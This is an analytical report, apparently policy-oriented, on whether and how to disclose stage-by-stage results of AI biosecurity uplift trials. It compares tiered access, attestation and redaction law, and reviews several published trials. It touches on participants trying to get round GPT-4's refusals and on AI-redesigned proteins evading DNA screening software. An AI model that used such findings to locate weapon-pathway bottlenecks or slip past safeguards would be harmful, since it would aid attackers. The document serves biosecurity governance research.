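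The hazard may also change over time. Lewis and colleagues advise judging information by its likely future hazard as well as its present one, since a technique that is expensive today may soon be cheap. In a stage table, the results with AI help outsiders assess a particular model, but they will go out of date with that model and could lose their value. The results without AI show where people tend to fail without help, and they may stay accurate and useful to attackers for much longer.

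But secrecy can also do permanent damage, particularly if it protects a mistaken safety claim. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards can be removed from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a developer wrongly concludes that such a model gives little uplift and releases it, publishing the stage results a year later will not undo the release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that evaluation methods are still immature and that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure, so more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts find improvements.

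Lewis and colleagues describe a case that shows how withholding data can prolong an error. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. Because no treatment existed, they obtained permission to publish without releasing the toxin's genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The original claim had overstated the danger, whereas critics of AI developers worry more about claims that understate it. In either case, outsiders cannot correct a claim without the data behind it. This is an argument for letting at least some outsiders see stage results, which developers could do while still keeping them from the public.

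The timing of the decision also matters. Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to suppress information at a late stage can backfire, because a public dispute over its release draws attention to the information and shows attackers which approaches experts consider dangerous. They cite the dispute over H5N1 bird flu experiments as one example of a late decision. Esvelt wants experts to review some kinds of research confidentially before the experiments begin, when they can still suggest a safer way to get the same benefit.

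An uplift trial is well suited to this approach because researchers choose its stages in advance. They could decide before recruiting anyone which stages to report together. A blank beside stage C in a table would reveal where to look, and merging C with D only after seeing the results might do the same.

### The unilateralist's curse

Permanence is a bigger problem when many groups can publish, because any one of them can make a result public. Esvelt worries that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a hazard. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this would happen too often even if everyone involved wanted only the common good.

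In their model, several groups each estimate the value of an initiative, and any group can carry it out alone. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The group with the highest estimate decides the outcome, because it acts if its estimate is positive, whatever the others think. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, for the same reason that the winner of an auction tends to overpay. If the true value is V, there are N groups, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one group goes ahead is:

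P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose that publishing a stage table would do net harm, with a true value of V = −1, and that each group's estimate of V has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would mistakenly publish 16% of the time. The probability that at least one group publishes is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten, even though no group is reckless or biased.

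Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is to allow for the curse when deciding. In an example where the true values of initiatives and the errors in the estimates vary equally, they calculate that each of two groups should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Another way is to defer to a vote or a shared institution. Their example is the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety, and kept to the pause until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year. Pooling evidence would also help, but the evidence may itself be the hazardous information, as it would be if developers shared their stage tables with each other to decide whether to release them.

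The model only partly fits uplift trials. It counts only groups that could reveal the same information, and often only one developer has the results of its own trial. The curse applies when several groups can run comparable trials, or when a withheld table has many readers, any of whom could leak it. The formula also assumes that the groups' errors are independent. Researchers who read the same papers and share the same assumptions will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding groups raises the risk less than the formula implies.

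The curse is reversed when every member of a group must agree before the group can act. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good initiatives fail too often. A consortium of developers that let any member veto publication of joint results would probably publish too little.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters who ignored their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed the majority of those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. They respond that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have offset an excessive deference to authority that has since weakened.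 *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, makes their concession central to its case against them.

Whether the unilateralist's curse supports withholding the results of an uplift trial probably depends on who holds them. Academic careers reward publication, as Lewis and colleagues observe, so university researchers may well publish too readily. A developer with an awkward result has commercial reasons to withhold it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that conformity makes matters worse when there is already a bias against acting, which here means publishing, so the curse is a weak reason for a developer to withhold evidence about its own model.

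### Legal limits on uplift studies

Publishing some results may be illegal, whatever the benefits. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They consider this risk greatest for uplift studies of real-world tasks. Governments also often classify relevant data, especially data on states' use of AI. Bengio and colleagues say the resulting gap in evidence adds to the uncertainty about how much AI increases biological and chemical risks.

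*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that acquiring a dangerous biological agent, or even part of one, could be a criminal offence even for someone who only wants to improve biosecurity. It also argues that demonstrating a threat in practice may create a worse information hazard than describing it in theory, and that any such work should probably be done by professional threat assessors within a security classification system.

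None of this bans publishing success rates. The warning from Bengio and colleagues covers a wide range of studies, and a table of percentages from a harmless laboratory exercise is very different from a weapons experiment. A cautious lawyer might still advise against publishing a table that names the dangerous step each exercise represents. A developer that prefers not to publish for other reasons can also cite legal caution, and outsiders who cannot see the table cannot easily tell which reason applies.

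Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often use benign stand-ins because of these constraints. A stand-in lowers the legal risk and keeps dangerous materials out of the trial, but it does not remove the information hazard from the results. The better success on the stand-in predicts success on the dangerous task, the more useful its stage rates are to both analysts and attackers. Rates from a less predictive stand-in are therefore safer to publish but less useful to analysts.

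## The case for giving full results only to selected readers

A stage table is useful to both analysts and attackers, but a developer can often tell them apart. Supporters of graded access would give the full table to vetted readers who need it. Everyone else would see a summary, ideally with some assurance from outside the company that it is fair.

This position rests on the claim that few people need the whole table, and the arithmetic of the invented pathway gives that claim some support. Because stage rates multiply, a change at one stage alters the end-to-end rate by the same proportion whatever the other rates are. A supplier with some control over stage C can work out by what proportion a restriction would cut the number of people who finish, without knowing the rates at A, B or D. A rival developer who learns only that AI help multiplies success at B by 1.6 knows that removing the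 same help would divide AI-assisted success by 1.6. Many defenders could therefore manage with a single row. Government agencies choosing among many defences and risk modellers studying attackers unlike the volunteers need every row, but there are few such readers, and most have an employer who can confirm their identity.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum set out three tiers for reporting evaluations of AI and biology. It based them on discussions with experts and described them as its member firms' preliminary thinking.

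| Tier | Who sees it | Contents relevant to an uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general design, participants' expertise and training, models tested, example tasks, high-level findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed analysis of results, general account of how evaluators enhanced the model |
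| Private | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Exploitable vulnerabilities of specific models, training data, private datasets |

A threat model describes who might attack and how, so a fully specified one would list the stages of the pathway. Pathway details therefore belong in the second tier, and the Forum adds that for the gravest threats they should stay mostly private even among trusted readers. It also names uplift studies as a kind of evaluation whose detailed methods should stay within trusted networks.

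The Forum does not mention stage-level success rates, and two of its entries suggest different ways to treat them. It wants public reports to state how participants performed, because readers need this to interpret the results and it "likely would not exacerbate risks". But it restricts detailed analysis of results to trusted networks. A table that names the stages would probably belong in the restricted tier, since the names alone would reveal much of the threat model. If the stages were labelled A to D instead, the same numbers might count as participant performance and go in the public tier. However, the letters would offer limited protection if a specialist could match them to real steps from their order or from the example tasks, which the Forum also places in the public tier.

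Several entries, including high-level findings, detailed analysis and threat models, can change tier depending on what the evaluation found. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is presumably little capability to exploit. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers might publish only the overall level of risk. Basing openness on the result makes sense for information about the model, but less for a stage table. Suppose the AI group in the invented trial had done no better than the control group at any stage. The developer could truthfully claim that the model gave no uplift, but the table supporting the claim would still show that four out of five people who reach C fail there.

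Official guidance in Canada leaves a similar gap. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the federal industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators decide deliberately what to withhold. Its examples are datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial testing that could help malicious actors, and test questions that might end up in a model's training data. The percentage of volunteers who passed a stage doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

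### The H5N1 papers

Sorting information into tiers achieves little unless someone can get the restricted part to the right people. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government said it would develop a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them.

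No such channel existed, and nobody managed to build one in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought researchers, journal editors, funders and officials together in Geneva. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up restricted access quickly across so many countries. In March the US board examined revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier also had to obtain a Dutch export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. The papers appeared in full in May and June.

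The lack of a channel for sharing the details with selected readers was only one reason for the reversal, because the board had also received new information about the risks and benefits of the work. But without a channel, the choice was between a redacted paper whose missing details nobody could get and a full paper that anyone could read, which made the case for the full paper much stronger. Laboratories and health agencies in many countries had a legitimate reason to see the details, which might have helped them watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Fewer readers would have a legitimate reason to see a stage table, and a developer planning an uplift trial knows months ahead that it will have to decide who can see it. The H5N1 case is therefore a better argument for arranging access early than for giving up on restricted access.

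### The Microsoft and IBBIS arrangement

A team at Microsoft arranged access to its results before publishing. *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, describes a confidential project that began in late 2023. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern in ways that escaped the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order. They worked with those companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers to improve the software, and delayed public disclosure until the improvements were in wide use.

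The team still had to decide how much of the method to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity bodies and policy experts, who disagreed. Some urged full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on a tiered-access scheme run by a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper in October 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to handle an information hazard.

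The scheme sorts the data and code into tiers by potential hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software. Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS could no longer run the scheme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment intended to pay for storage and distribution indefinitely.

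Two features of Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS would suit uplift trials well. Critics of Microsoft's work apply to IBBIS rather than to the company itself, and an endowment leaves its recipient less dependent on the donor's goodwill than a yearly grant would. Few universities could afford a similar arrangement, so academics with one stage table to protect would need an existing service that accepted tables from others.

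The timing of wider release would be harder to carry over. Microsoft and its partners could repair much of the weakness they had found, which made the details less dangerous and gave IBBIS a natural time to consider releasing them. A stage table has no equivalent repair, and its rates for unaided participants may stay informative after the model is no longer used, so a date for declassifying the whole table would be hard to choose. The Frontier Model Forum suggests releasing details of a vulnerability more widely once developers have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Only the set period could apply to a stage table, and its length would be largely arbitrary.

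Managed access also gives less control over results than over tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), applies it to the tools themselves, and someone who runs such a tool on a server can close a user's account. But a reader who has seen a stage table will still know that C is the hard stage, whatever the person who shared it does later.

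### Vetting, leaks and the people left out

How well selective access works depends on who chooses the readers. The Frontier Model Forum lists the kinds of people who might belong to a trusted network but gives no procedure for joining one or for appealing against a refusal. A developer that draws up its own list can leave out the people most likely to embarrass it without having to say so. A government body has less commercial interest in the result, but may favour its own citizens or treat any study of weapons as secret. An independent committee like the one at IBBIS seems the best of these choices, provided its members don't owe their positions to the developer.

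The number of readers matters as much as who they are. Suppose each reader of a restricted table has a 20% chance of noticing an ordinary mistake, such as a total that doesn't match its parts, and a 1% chance of noticing a subtle one that takes unusual expertise to spot. Suppose each also has a 1% chance per year of leaking the table, through carelessness, on purpose or because they were hacked.

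| Number of readers | Chance that someone notices an ordinary mistake | Chance that someone notices a subtle mistake | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 26% | 26% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 95% |

The percentages are invented, and the last two columns match only because both start from 1%, but the pattern would be similar for other small starting percentages. Ten readers are enough to find most ordinary mistakes at a modest risk. Finding subtle ones takes hundreds of readers, by which time a leak is close to certain and restricting access has little advantage over publishing. A developer can do better than this if it knows which unusual expertise it needs and invites someone who has it, but this is difficult for mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Vetted readers with similar training may also do worse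 than the table suggests.

Stage results are unusually easy to leak. The material that IBBIS protects includes data and software, which a reader would have to copy to leak. The most sensitive finding in a stage table may be one sentence long, so a reader could reveal it in conversation, or by asking a supplier a pointed question about a single product, without breaking the letter of a non-disclosure agreement. Supporters of graded access can reply that even an imperfect barrier means attackers need more time and contacts, and that unsophisticated attackers, who have the most to gain from the table, are the least likely to hear expert gossip. That seems right for casual leaks, but it is less reassuring once someone has posted the table online.

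Non-disclosure terms create another problem, because they restrict critics as well as people who would leak the results. Suppose a vetted analyst concludes that a developer has understated the risk from its model because the trial excluded people with training for B. The analyst may announce this conclusion but not the rates behind it. If the developer denies it, the public cannot check who is right. A scheme could reduce the problem by letting readers publish conclusions without the developer's approval and by sending disputes to the body that holds the table.

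Some people would probably never get as far as signing an agreement, because applicants who must give an affiliation are at a disadvantage if the committee doesn't know their institution or they don't have one. This would count against independent researchers and journalists, and against health officials in poorer countries who have no contacts at AI companies. Excluding them can also weaken cooperation. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples with the World Health Organization's laboratories, objecting that companies used such samples to make vaccines it could not afford. Fouchier's laboratory had worked with a strain from Indonesia, so a plan to restrict the details of his work to approved readers raised the question of whether Indonesia would be among them.

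An attack planned with the help of a widely available AI model could happen anywhere, and a country outside the trusted network would have to plan its defences from the public summary. Sharing single rows of the table might help here as well. An agency that controls access to whatever C requires could receive only the result for C, which would make it easier to include agencies the committee knows little about. But several agencies with one row each could combine them into the whole table, so the committee would have to record which rows it gave to whom.

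### Attestation

For readers who don't receive the full results, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends an attestation, a statement from an independent body that has seen and checked the withheld details. Developers may omit sensitive details from a public report if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety or security institute, and include its attestation in the report. The standard scores reports against 28 criteria, and a developer loses no marks for an omission if the report confirms that a third party saw the specific information and the third party attests to it.

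The standard gives examples of information that could be too dangerous to print, including detailed instructions for critical parts of an attack. Developers may also use attestations wherever they reasonably believe that disclosure would be against the public interest, which could cover a stage table even though success rates are not instructions. The sample texts show how to make an omission informative. In one of them, the developer blacks out steps of a procedure but states how many steps are missing, roughly how many words they took up, and how hard the question was compared with others in the test. A report on an uplift trial could likewise state how many stages the trial had and how many people attempted each one, while leaving out the success rates.

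Version 1 of the standard covers only benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that an AI model answers without human participants. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with practitioners. It advises evaluators to describe the task in as much detail as is feasible and advisable given the hazards, and to explain how they designed it, how they recruited participants, how much training in AI use they provided, and what the study was too small to show. The appendix makes no recommendation about success rates at each stage. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* still used version 1 as the latest version, and excluded uplift studies from its comparison because they were outside the standard's scope.

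<br>

According to the same comparison, several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, so attestation would not require an entirely new channel. In another sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer tells the British and American institutes, before testing, which results would make it raise a model's risk level. An institute with this record could confirm that the developer didn't move the threshold after seeing the data, which a reader can't do from the finished table alone.

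That sample text also shows how an attestation can be accurate and still mislead. It lists five conditions, three of which would have to hold, and one is an uplift effect on novices of at least 30 percentage points. In the invented trial, end-to-end success rose by only 4.64 points, but success at stage B rose by exactly 30, from 50% to 80%. An institute could truthfully attest that the effect on completing the pathway had stayed below the threshold, and readers would not learn that one stage had reached it. To avoid this, an attestation would have to state which outcome the institute compared with the threshold and whether any single stage would have met it. The second statement would reveal something about the table, but not which stage met the threshold.

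Readers' confidence in an attestation should also depend on how thorough the checking was. Suppose that one in five claims of low uplift is wrong, and that an institute approves every correct claim. If it catches 80% of the wrong ones, about 5% of the claims it approves are wrong. If it catches only 30%, about 15% are wrong, which is not much better than the 20% with no checking. The attestation might be worded identically in both cases, so to tell them apart, readers would need to know how long the institute had, whether it saw the raw data or only the developer's analysis, and how often it refuses to approve a claim.

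A developer that can choose its own attestor could also look for a lenient one. If three institutes each independently catch 80% of wrong claims, a developer that asks each in turn and publishes the first approval will get a wrong claim approved 49% of the time. Naming the attestor before the trial begins would prevent this, as would requiring the report to name every body that examined the data.

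Even a careful attestor can only answer the questions it has considered. An analyst who expects attackers to be better trained than the volunteers, or to hire help for C, will want to recalculate the result, and can't do that from a statement that the developer's own calculation is sound. The institute could run such calculations on request, using the analyst's assumptions about the attackers. Without that service, attestation can replace open checking of whether a developer did what it reported, but not open argument about what the results mean for attackers unlike the participants.

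### Redaction in law

Developers who redact a safety report may still have to show a regulator the full text, and that regulator would be an obvious attestor. These rules differ considerably between jurisdictions.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter write a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They need to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove anything from the summary that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

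California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law doesn't require them to send that text to a regulator routinely. This falls short of graded access because the unredacted text may have no readers outside the developer.

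New York's legislature passed a compromise in its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. Developers would have published their safety protocols with redactions, while the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for copies redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June text shows what legislators considered but is a less reliable guide to what developers will have to do.

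Under the European and Californian rules, a developer can publish a summary that gives the overall result of an uplift trial without mentioning that a stage table exists, so it has no redaction to justify. The AI Office might see the table if the developer put it in the full report, but the Code doesn't require the Office to tell the public whether the summary is fair. A developer that wants people to believe its summary would still have to arrange an attestation itself.

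## What trials and model reports have disclosed

Few rules require anyone to publish stage results, so outsiders know only what each research team has chosen to release. At least three teams have published step-by-step results from a real trial and named the steps. When teams explain what they withheld for safety, they mostly mention instructions and model answers rather than success rates.

### The Active Site trial

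The most detailed results from a sizeable trial come from Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices had access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both arms attempted five tasks that together model a virology workflow. Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI arm could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

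Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

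Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval and an 85.5% probability that AI provides any benefit.

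The 1.42 figure is a prediction for some other task of the same kind, not a stage ratio, so it can't be used to calculate a total for the three core tasks. A reader who multiplied it across the three tasks would get 2.86, but the model's estimate for them together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues also published full stage-level results. They give each arm's success rate at every task, the share of people who reached a milestone partway through, how long people took and how many attempts they needed. They divide four of the tasks into 22 steps, define each step, and show in a flow diagram how many people in each arm completed it. The AI arm had more completions at 21 of the 22 steps.

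That count is less conclusive than it sounds. Nobody can complete a later step in a task without passing the earlier ones, so an advantage at the first step tends to carry through to the rest. If AI only persuaded more people to start, the AI arm could still be ahead at most steps. The 22 comparisons are therefore closer to four, one for each task, and the same people took part in all four. When the researchers modelled how far people progressed in each task, they put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%. The AI arm was ahead on the milestones for three tasks and level on the fourth, which ten people in each arm reached. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, puts the AI arm ahead at 16 of 17 steps and does not explain why its count differs.

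The same summary describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances at each one, but this does not hold for the published task rates, which are shares of everyone who entered the trial. One core task was open only to people who had passed another, and people who did well at one task may also have been more likely to do well at others. Multiplying the published rates gives completion rates of about 2% with AI and 1.2% without, far below the actual 5.2% and 6.6%. An outsider who did this would also conclude that AI raised the number of finishers, when the trial found slightly fewer in the AI arm.

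Even a complete stage table from a real trial can be hard to interpret for other reasons. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants chose which of the available tasks to work on, and the researchers released tasks at different times. The researchers warn that they cannot cleanly separate AI's effect on a single task from the effects of these arrangements.

The detail does let readers see how much the results depend on the researchers' choices, which a report that gave only the totals could have omitted. For one task, the P value is 0.059 if the analysis includes everyone who entered the trial, but 0.025 if it is limited to people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also disclose that they lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level after the trial had ended, but before they knew who had used AI. Four people in the control arm admitted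 to occasional use of AI tools, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

### What Active Site left out, and who approved release

The researchers chose tasks that used low-risk materials and were "chemically and biologically discontinuous", so that together they did not amount to making anything dangerous. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work. The published counts therefore cover only part of a pathway.

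One set of tables compares the two arms by traits such as education, field of study and prior laboratory experience, and another shows how many people succeeded at each task. Readers therefore cannot tell how many people with a degree succeeded. The researchers report subgroup effects for only one task because too few people succeeded at the others. They found no trait that clearly changed the effect of AI, but the interval for laboratory experience is wide enough that each standard deviation of extra experience could shrink AI's effect on the odds of success by two thirds or increase it by a third.

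The paper's data statement lists only the preregistration and the analysis plan. It does not mention participant-level data, which would let readers compute any breakdown they wanted, or the chat logs and laboratory notebooks that the researchers collected, which might contain model answers that are hazardous in their own right. The analysis code is public, with instructions for reproducing the results.

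A ten-member advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorized publication. One member represented the Frontier Model Forum and another the charity Sentinel Bio, both of which helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or its implementation. They do not give the board's reasons for authorizing publication or say whether it asked for any cuts.

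The reasons would be useful to other teams, because the Forum's reporting tiers, published a year earlier, would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks. Publishing the tables may still be compatible with the tiers, which allow more openness when an evaluation finds little danger. This trial used harmless tasks and found no large effect. But a team whose trial found a large effect could not tell from the paper whether the same board would have let it publish equivalent tables.

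The board's decision also covered more than a technical appendix. Active Site's summary, published in its newsletter, names the five tasks and gives both arms' success rates for each.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos pilot disclosed even more in one respect, although it had far fewer participants. Ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience spent about three days on a common, harmless procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports how many people in each arm passed each day's work, and its table of individual results, mentioned earlier, lets readers follow the same person from one day to the next.

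Three of the five AI users finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five people in the control arm. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. The researchers offered help to people who got stuck, so even the control arm's results do not show what people can do on their own.

The Los Alamos team concluded that studies of this kind should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. The team prefers a detailed record of successes and failures at key points, along with observations of how people use the AI system. If other researchers adopt this view, stage-level results will be the main product of a trial rather than a supplement to its overall result, and a team that withheld them would have little left to publish.

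The laboratory's human-subjects review board approved the study before anyone enrolled. Such boards exist to protect volunteers, so the approval does not show that anyone considered the hazard of publishing the pass rates. That hazard may have been small, because the task was harmless and many biology students learn it.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI published results by stage two years before the Active Site paper. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes its study of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The 100 participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants answered five written questions, one for each of five stages of making a biological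 threat, in a session of up to five hours.

Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Average accuracy scores, on a ten-point scale, were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Charts break down the results by stage, group and arm, and the text names some of the stages at which the model made a difference to students.

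The experts gained more than the students, but OpenAI had given them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some spent time trying to get round its refusals. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their expertise, the difference in safeguards, or both.

These scores are also not success rates. Graders awarded points for including the key steps, and gave no credit for advanced steps if an answer missed a preliminary one. In principle, only a ten meant that the answer would work, so the nearest thing to a success rate is the share of people who scored ten. For four of the five questions, very few people scored even nine. OpenAI therefore counted how many reached eight, which it treated as a level of concern, but a plan that scored eight at every stage would not work. Multiplying such figures would therefore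 not give an end-to-end rate, unlike in the invented pathway.

Testing each stage separately also affected the headline result. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five measures, five stages and two groups made 50 comparisons, and a standard correction for all of them would require a P value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. OpenAI says in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The total was therefore more suggestive of a benefit than the separate stages, the reverse of Active Site's trial, where the steps suggested a benefit but the total showed none. A developer that can choose between the two analyses after seeing the data can pick the more reassuring one, which is a good reason to fix the choice in advance.

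OpenAI withheld the list of tasks and the grading guides, citing information hazards. It published one sample task with examples of the grading criteria and a partly redacted model answer. It also says raw data accompany the study. OpenAI evidently worried much more about the questions and answers than about the scores.

Some of OpenAI's precautions concerned the participants rather than the readers. Each task involved a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the five answers into one plan. Participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also limited the number of participants, partly because it expected other developers to run similar studies, and each one exposes more people to dangerous information. A smaller study, however, produces less precise results. Gryphon Scientific's ethics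 process covered the participants' consent, but OpenAI does not name any outside body that reviewed the decision to publish.

### RAND's red teams

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study in the same month as OpenAI's, with a coarser outcome. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams playing attackers to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The study found no significant difference in the viability of the plans (P = 0.64).

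RAND compared whole plans, so its study cannot show whether a model improved one part of a plan but not another. With 15 teams, it could also have missed a fairly large effect on whole plans. OpenAI gave several possible reasons why its own results showed signs of a benefit and RAND's did not, including its larger sample, different tasks and grading, and use of a version of GPT-4 without refusals. Neither study provides much evidence about models released since.

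### Scores by benchmark

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect than any of the studies above. The researchers, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight benchmarks, some public and some private. Ten novices without scientific training answered questions for six of the benchmarks over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with AI or without it. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

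The study's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4 times. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the uplift ratio for the same data, so 4.16 is not directly comparable with Active Site's 1.42, which is a different measure.

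Even on the same scale, the two studies differ greatly. Active Site tested physical work in a laboratory, while Zhang and colleagues tested work that people could do at a computer and describe the effect in the laboratory as an open question. Only ten volunteers supplied the answers for six of the eight benchmarks, so those results depend heavily on how well those ten used the models. On many of the benchmarks, the models scored higher on their own than the people using them did, which suggests that more skilled users would have gained more.

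Zhang and colleagues published average scores with and without AI for all eight benchmarks, along with scores for the models alone. They also published expert scores for four benchmarks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. AI users did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, both groups received the most important source in advance, which may have reduced how much the models could help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

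An attacker could learn from these scores which subjects a model is good at. But benchmarks are not steps in a sequence, so the scores do not combine into a rate for a whole pathway and cannot reveal a bottleneck in one. The hazard is weaker than that of a stage table, and developers disclose much the same information whenever they publish a model's benchmark scores.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the hazard in the results themselves most explicitly. In an impact statement, they accept that their study creates an attention hazard, because it shows that people with little training can perform at expert level with AI. They argue that concealing the evidence would leave the people who design safeguards less prepared, and they say they omitted operational and instructional detail and concentrated on aggregated results. But aggregation does not reduce the hazard they describe, because it comes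 from the headline finding. The justification is also the researchers' own, whereas Active Site's board included people outside the research team.

### Verdicts by weapon type

In a study published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues collected detailed scores and turned them into simple verdicts. Participants had some relevant education but no degree in the subject. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, each intended to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned without the AI model and then used it to revise their plans, a second never had the model, and a third had it from the start.

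Two panels of specialists, one technical and one operational, scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers could use the scores for each element to compile a table of expert ratings by stage in every domain. The paper lists the elements of each chain and the measures used to score them, and includes an abbreviated sample of the grading guide. OpenAI had withheld its grading guides as an information hazard, so two developers have made different decisions about similar material. Specialists from the consultancy Nemesys Insights took part in the study and co-wrote the paper.

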